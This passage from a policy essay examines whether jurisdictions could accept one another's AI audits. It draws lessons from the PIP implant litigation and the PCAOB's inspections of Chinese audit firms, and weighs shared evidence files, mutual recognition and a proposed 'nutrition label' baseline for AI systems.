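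The victims' chances of compensation depended on the court. A German court dismissed a claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). A French court found the firm liable the same year, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2015, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages. In February 2021, the judges in Aix-en-Provence ordered the firm to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. Three months later, judges in Paris dismissed many other claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The French Supreme Court was still ruling on these cases in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

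Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the criminal courts also recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim when they convicted PIP's executives. That recognition doesn't settle whether a more careful auditor would have caught them. According to Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, the case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical-device rules, which now require unannounced visits at least once every five years.

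A country that accepts a foreign AI certificate would face both problems. It would need to know whether the auditor had examined the model or only the company's procedures, and whether its citizens could sue the auditor if the certificate was wrong.

### When China blocked American inspectors

Recognizing foreign audits depends on being able to check the auditors, and their governments can prevent those checks. Chinese companies that sell shares in the United States must publish audited accounts, and firms in mainland China or Hong Kong often do the audits. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is supposed to inspect those firms. In December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that it couldn't inspect them completely because of positions taken by the Chinese authorities, who had long treated some audit papers as possible state secrets.

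The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* describes a law from December 2020 that requires the US securities regulator, after such a finding, to act against companies that use the uninspected firms. Originally, the regulator had to ban trading in their shares if the obstruction lasted three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

China relented before any ban took effect, and in December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had gained complete access. This potentially saved hundreds of Chinese companies from losing their American listings, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The PCAOB said that only the threat of a ban had made the access possible. It chose the two firms it inspected without consulting the Chinese government, saw their full audit papers and interviewed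 their staff, TMTPost reported.

The inspections led to penalties. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines on three China-based firms and four individuals. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm that had worked on the accounts of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain. The PCAOB's access isn't permanent. A statement carried by the legal publisher CCH stressed that the board would decide every year whether it still had access.

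Supervising AI auditors abroad could be even harder. The PCAOB could inspect the firms' work because accountants keep detailed records of what they checked. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking notes or making copies, so a regulator in Illinois or overseas who later wanted to review the audit might have few records to examine. Governments also have stronger reasons to keep frontier AI secret than to protect most companies' accounts.

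### Does AI meet the conditions for mutual recognition?

These cases suggest that recognizing foreign audits requires stable criteria, comparable laws, oversight of the auditors, a way to withdraw recognition, and enough trade to justify the effort.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 have stayed the same since 2023, so certifiers in different countries can apply them in similar ways. The criteria for testing models are much less settled, and the models change too. Common Criteria partly deals with the problem of changing products. A certificate applies to one version, but the evaluator can also check how the manufacturer handles flaws reported later, and the countries in the arrangement recognise that check as well. An AI auditor could similarly certify one version of the furniture shop's agent and the process for updating it. But that works only if updates are small, and a new model can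 behave quite differently from the one it replaces.

MDSAP shows that laws don't have to match for regulators to use the same audit. Its five regulators all want a sound quality system, and auditors can add each country's extra requirements to that common core. AI laws have less in common. An EU authority would learn little about whether a face-recognition system is accurate enough from an Illinois audit of a developer's plan for catastrophic risk. Illinois and the two other US states with frontier laws are a much better match, but those two have no audit requirement that an Illinois report could satisfy.

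AI auditing is weakest at checking the auditors. Accreditation bodies check the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody checks the firms that will audit frontier developers in Illinois. A Japanese regulator who received an American audit of a frontier model would have to judge the auditor's competence without help. Common Criteria's members wouldn't accept a security evaluation, even of a firewall, from a lab that nobody had checked.

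AI models can be easier to withdraw than implants. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off everywhere within hours, while surgeons had to remove PIP's implants one patient at a time. However, nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Withdrawing trust from an AI auditor is harder. If only about ten organisations in the world can assess frontier models, a regulator that excludes one may be unable to replace it, and the auditor knows this. The threat against Chinese companies worked because American investors had plenty of other shares to buy. Few governments could credibly threaten to shut out a leading AI developer, although the United States and the EU probably could.

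The value of trade is the hardest condition to judge. For ordinary systems such as hiring tools, thousands of makers could eventually benefit, as with medical devices, but there is little duplication to remove now. The EU lets makers of hiring tools assess themselves, so a maker would gain nothing there if European authorities recognised its New York bias audit.

If four jurisdictions each required a separate $1 million audit of the same eight frontier developers, the audits would cost $32 million a year. Fully recognizing each other's audits would save $24 million of that, which is small next to these companies' revenues. The saving in people would matter far more. Four separate rounds of audits would need about 213 full-time specialists instead of 53, and there may be only about 60 in the world.

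## Which parts of an AI audit could another jurisdiction accept?

Regulators and customers abroad could reuse many of an audit's test results and much of its findings about how the developer works. They would have to check the auditor's credentials against their own rules. They could rarely adopt the legal conclusion, because it concerns compliance with another jurisdiction's law. Illinois, California and the EU have no agreement to accept one another's audits of frontier models. The most practical design for auditing these models is a shared file of evidence from which each jurisdiction draws its own conclusion.

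### One Illinois report and three more readers

Suppose a large frontier developer receives its yearly Illinois audit report in March 2029. It is about to release the audited model in the EU, whose Code of Practice it has signed. It also wants to show that it follows California's frontier law and sell the model to a retailer in Singapore that plans to build a customer-service agent on it.

The auditor concluded that the developer had substantially complied with Illinois law. That law doesn't require auditors to test models, but this auditor hired independent specialists, who tried 1,000 times to get the model's help with a biological weapon and succeeded three times.

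| Part of the report | EU | California | Retailer in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Reusable if the tests meet the Code's rules; other risks need new tests | Reusable as evidence, but the state requires no audit | Little use; the retailer's agent needs its own tests |
| Findings about internal processes | Mostly reusable, with extra checks | Almost all reusable | Reusable if the retailer agrees |
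| Auditor's credentials | The developer must show that the testers qualify | Registration needed for an audit under California law | The retailer decides |
| Legal conclusion | Not reusable | Not reusable, although the duties are similar | Not a substitute for promises in the contract |

The test results could go into the Model Report, the safety file that the developer gives the EU's AI Office before release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code, requires testers to have adequate access and enough time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Testers must also be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The developer has to supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it would have to repeat a test if nobody kept the transcripts.

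Some tests for the Code would be new in any case. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code covers models that help human hackers.

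The same figures could also lead to different decisions. Suppose the developer's own safety framework allows a success rate of up to 1% per attempt. The model's rate is 0.3%, so the Illinois auditor reports no deviation. The AI Office might trust the specialists' count but consider an attacker who makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, and the office could find that risk unacceptable.

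Findings about internal processes should be easier for another jurisdiction to accept. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on California's law. A developer that wrote its own framework this way could show the same records to the EU and California authorities. Under the Code, a company's oversight board should also receive assurance that the company's risk management works, from outside auditors where appropriate. The Illinois auditor's assessment of internal controls could provide some of that assurance.

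The EU would need a few more checks. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting. Signatories must also normally update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months. California would need fewer additional checks because the Illinois law generally tracks California's, as the law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

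An auditor's credentials are only partly reusable across jurisdictions. The Illinois Act requires the report to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods, which gives a foreign reader details to check (Illinois General Assembly). But the Code requires testers to have expertise in the particular risk, experience of model evaluations and good information security. An accounting firm might be an excellent choice for Illinois but lack the required risk expertise and evaluation experience. The developer would then have to rely on specialists' qualifications instead of the firm's.

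Another jurisdiction has to reach its own legal conclusion. "Substantially complied" refers to one section of one state's law. The AI Office has to apply EU law, and California's attorney general can interpret even identical wording differently. The retailer could reasonably take the report as a sign that the developer is well run, but it would still need a contract stating what the developer promises about the model.

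### Article 39 doesn't cover frontier audits

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body from outside the EU may do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Even a good American laboratory therefore can't do this work without an agreement between the United States and the EU.

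*Recital 127*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, refers to the EU's commitments under world trade rules and urges the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements. But the recital can't itself authorise a laboratory, and the 1998 EU-US agreement has no annex for AI. An American certifier could instead set up a European subsidiary and apply to a member state for designation.

Even a new agreement under Article 39 wouldn't help the developer in this case, because the article covers only the work of notified bodies. These bodies assess high-risk systems such as face recognition software, so makers of that software have the most to gain from Article 39. General-purpose models come under a different chapter, where developers can use foreign evaluators without a treaty if the evaluators meet the Code's conditions.

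The EU can also repeat the tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. When it chooses an expert, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This would weigh against appointing a firm that the developer had just paid for an Illinois audit, however skilled the firm was.

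### California's ban depends on what the audit is for

California's ban on unregistered auditors, which starts on 1 January 2029, covers only audits of compliance with "state law". AB 1405, as published on CalMatters, also requires registered auditors to list the California laws they work under. An audit that covers only Illinois law therefore probably doesn't require registration, even if the auditor visits an office in San Francisco, but a single audit sold to the developer to cover both states' laws probably does.

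An audit done under Illinois law may not qualify in California unless the auditor plans for that from the start. Illinois allows a developer to ban notes and copies, but an audit done that way would fail California's ten-year record-keeping rule. California's rules would also bar someone who helped run the developer's safety testing eight months earlier from working on the audit, while the Illinois law has no equivalent waiting period.

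AB 1405 also includes a clause against impeding audits required under other laws that become operative before its own "effective dates". It is unclear whether this protects an Illinois audit, because the Illinois duty begins in January 2028, before California's ban but probably after AB 1405 itself takes effect. The clause also may not cover other states' laws at all. Even if it does protect the audit, it would only stop California from obstructing it and wouldn't make California accept the result.

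California doesn't require the developer to have an audit, so an audit would mainly help there as evidence in court under SB 813. The text on GovBuddy ties that benefit to standards the state has identified. If California has named a suitable standard when the audit begins, the developer should ask its auditor to use it from the start.

### Accepting compliance with another law

A legislature can avoid duplication by treating compliance with another jurisdiction's law as compliance with its own. Illinois does this only for federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have treated a developer as meeting the bill's publication requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for advanced models.

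The bill shows that a state can accept foreign rules without a treaty. But a developer's promise to follow the EU's rules is much weaker evidence than an audit showing that it has. A better clause would accept an audit of specified EU duties and list the Illinois duties that still need checking.

### Some evidence can't leave the country

A regulator in another jurisdiction can rely on an audit only if it can see enough of the report. Illinois lets developers remove trade secrets from the published report. The EU's Code requires developers to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. However, it requires them to attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A badly drafted contract with the evaluators could therefore keep their report from the AI Office, even if it contained no state secrets.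 The contract should name the regulators who may read the full report.

Export controls are harder to deal with by contract. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even within the United States. Letting a German official read details of how the developer protects its model might therefore require a US licence. The developer could prepare a version of the audit report that gives the number of attacks, the success rate and the main weaknesses but omits the controlled details. That might be enough for the retailer, but a regulator that doubted the tests could not check them.

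The government decides whether classified evidence can be shared with another jurisdiction. If the US National Security Agency tested a model with secret hacking techniques, neither the developer nor its auditor could pass the results to the EU. At best, the EU might learn that the model had passed. It couldn't judge how hard the test was, so it would have to run its own.

### The case for recognition

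The argument for recognising foreign audits is that they overlap with domestic ones. Several governments want to know whether a developer tested its model properly and followed its own rules. A second team that asks the same questions usually learns less than the first. Few people can do this work, so each repeated audit takes specialists away from models that nobody has examined. Recognising foreign audits would free those specialists and cut developers' costs.

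Agreeing on audit methods could also make results easier to compare. Customers in Chicago, Paris and Singapore could compare two developers if both had taken the same test under the same conditions. If governments recognised each other's reports while every auditor used a different test, customers would have fewer reports to read but no better way to compare them.

### Objections to recognition

An audit that declares a model safe enough includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so a country that adopts its conclusion also adopts somebody else's values. This is a good reason for each country to draw its own conclusions, but a test result such as three successes in 1,000 attempts does not depend on those values. Values do affect what an auditor tests, however. The Illinois auditor had no legal reason to look for harmful manipulation, so the EU has to be free to add tests.

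Developers usually choose their auditors, and some jurisdictions will supervise auditors less strictly than others. If every jurisdiction had to accept every audit, a developer could pay $300,000 for a lenient audit instead of $1 million for a thorough one and still enter the same markets. A regulator that is free to refuse audits can avoid this by accepting only tests that it could rerun, or only auditors that have found faults planted in test models. This risk rules out automatic recognition of frontier audits for now, because nobody supervises the firms that would do them.

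Any auditor will miss some faults, and a second might catch them, especially if it uses different tools. Four governments that accept one shared audit instead of each requiring their own would lose that protection. They could spend part of the savings on a second team that uses different methods. If each team missed 30% of serious faults and their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss 9%, at half the cost of four audits. But no single government would have a reason to pay for the second team, so the recognition agreement would have to require it.

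**Loss of sovereignty.** A government that must accept a foreign audit can still protect its own people if it keeps the right to investigate and punish. Illinois keeps that right through its rule on federal equivalence, under which a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and breaks it also violates Illinois law. The EU also keeps a right to investigate. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission tested. Few smaller countries could enforce such a demand, but they already depend on what developers and foreign regulators tell them.

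International agreements can fix standards too early, because they take years to write and are hard to change, while methods for testing AI can go out of date in months. Policy can change quickly too. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how Australia's government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 and had dropped the plan by the end of 2025. An agreement based on those safeguards would already have needed rewriting.

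Waiting to set standards also causes problems. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national arrangements for assessment made complying with the EU's AI Act more burdensome than expected. A sensible compromise is to standardize the parts that change slowly, such as how to identify a model version or report the number of attempts, and leave attack methods to documents that experts can revise each year.

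### Three ways to design it

| | One global standard | Mutual recognition | Shared evidence file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What jurisdictions share | Criteria and methods | Conclusions of approved auditors | Test records and findings about processes |
| Who decides whether the developer passes | Each jurisdiction, using the same criteria | The approved auditor | Each jurisdiction, using its own criteria |
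| What it needs first | Agreement on acceptable risk | Trusted supervision of auditors | A common format and secure access |
| Main weakness | Slow to write and change | One bad audit spreads everywhere | Each jurisdiction still has to do some work |

One global standard would make results the most comparable, but it wouldn't by itself remove any duplication, because four governments could adopt identical criteria and each still require its own audit. Yoo also expects AI standards to vary by industry. That is a good argument against using one standard for both hospitals and shops, but a weaker one against using the same standard for hospitals in Chicago and Singapore.

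Mutual recognition saves the most work. It suits audits with stable criteria and supervised auditors, so accreditation bodies can already apply it to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but audits of frontier AI don't yet have stable criteria or supervised auditors.

With a shared evidence file, the developer would keep one secure record of the audit, including the exact model version, the prompts and transcripts, the rules for judging replies, the auditors' names and anything they couldn't examine. Each authority would read the file, order extra tests if needed and reach its own conclusion. Illinois and California already require auditors to record some of this.

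The savings depend on how much of the work is common to all the jurisdictions. Suppose four jurisdictions each want a 1,000-day audit of eight frontier developers, and that 700 of those days go on evidence they all need. At 150 audit days per person a year, the work would require the following numbers of full-time auditors:

| Arrangement | Auditor days per developer | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
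| Four separate audits | 4,000 | 213 |
| Shared file, with 300 days of local work in each jurisdiction | 1,900 | 101 |
| Full mutual recognition | 1,000 | 53 |

A shared file would halve the number of auditors needed to 101, but there may be only about 60 frontier specialists. Much of the local work is legal. If lawyers and ordinary auditors could do 200 of the 300 local days, the number of specialists needed would fall to about 59. Governments would then get most of the benefit of recognition without accepting anyone else's verdict.

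### The minimum baseline proposed at ICML 2026

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposed a common format for part of such a file. Every AI system would carry a "nutrition label", a structured document that software can read and check. The required minimum covers three subjects:

- **Bias:** at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups.
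- **Energy:** the energy used to run the system, measured under stated conditions, and the energy used in its final training run.
- **Data:** the sources of the training data, the places they cover and any limits on their use.

The label doesn't set a pass mark. In the paper's example, a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first has an impact ratio of 0.87, which each country could judge by its own limit. Countries that define fairness differently could each use the measure they need, if the developer had reported it. In the slides for their talk, Wasi and colleagues only recommended breaking results down by group. The paper requires it, which is better because an overall score can hide poor treatment of one group.

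A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the figures since the developer signed them, but not that the test was fair. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to rerun tests on the same data. This would expose invented results, but if the developer had chosen easy test cases, the second run would give the same inflated score. Auditors would also need to check how the developer chose the data, or add cases of their own.

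The baseline suits hiring tools much better than frontier models. The AI Office could not learn from its three required subjects whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The format has fields for security and safety, but governments would have to agree on what to put in them, such as the number of attacks and the testers' access.

Critics worry that such labels would favour large companies, which already have compliance staff. Wasi and colleagues reply that small firms suffer more from following several incompatible sets of rules. That is convincing for small firms that export, but those that sell only at home would have an extra form to fill in for little benefit. A short baseline and free software for producing the label would help.

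The proposal doesn't depend on a treaty. Wasi and colleagues compare the label to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. These lists spread after the US government began to require them from suppliers. Large buyers of AI could require the label in the same way. The retailer in Singapore could make it a condition of its contract with the developer, and could also ask for the results of attacks on customer-service agents.
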